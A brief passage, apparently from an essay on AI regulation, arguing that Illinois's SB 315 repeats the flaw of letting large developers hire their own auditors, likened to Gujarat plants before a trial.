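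Binding rules can also repeat the mistake of having companies hire their own auditors. Illinois's SB 315 has each large developer do so, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial.
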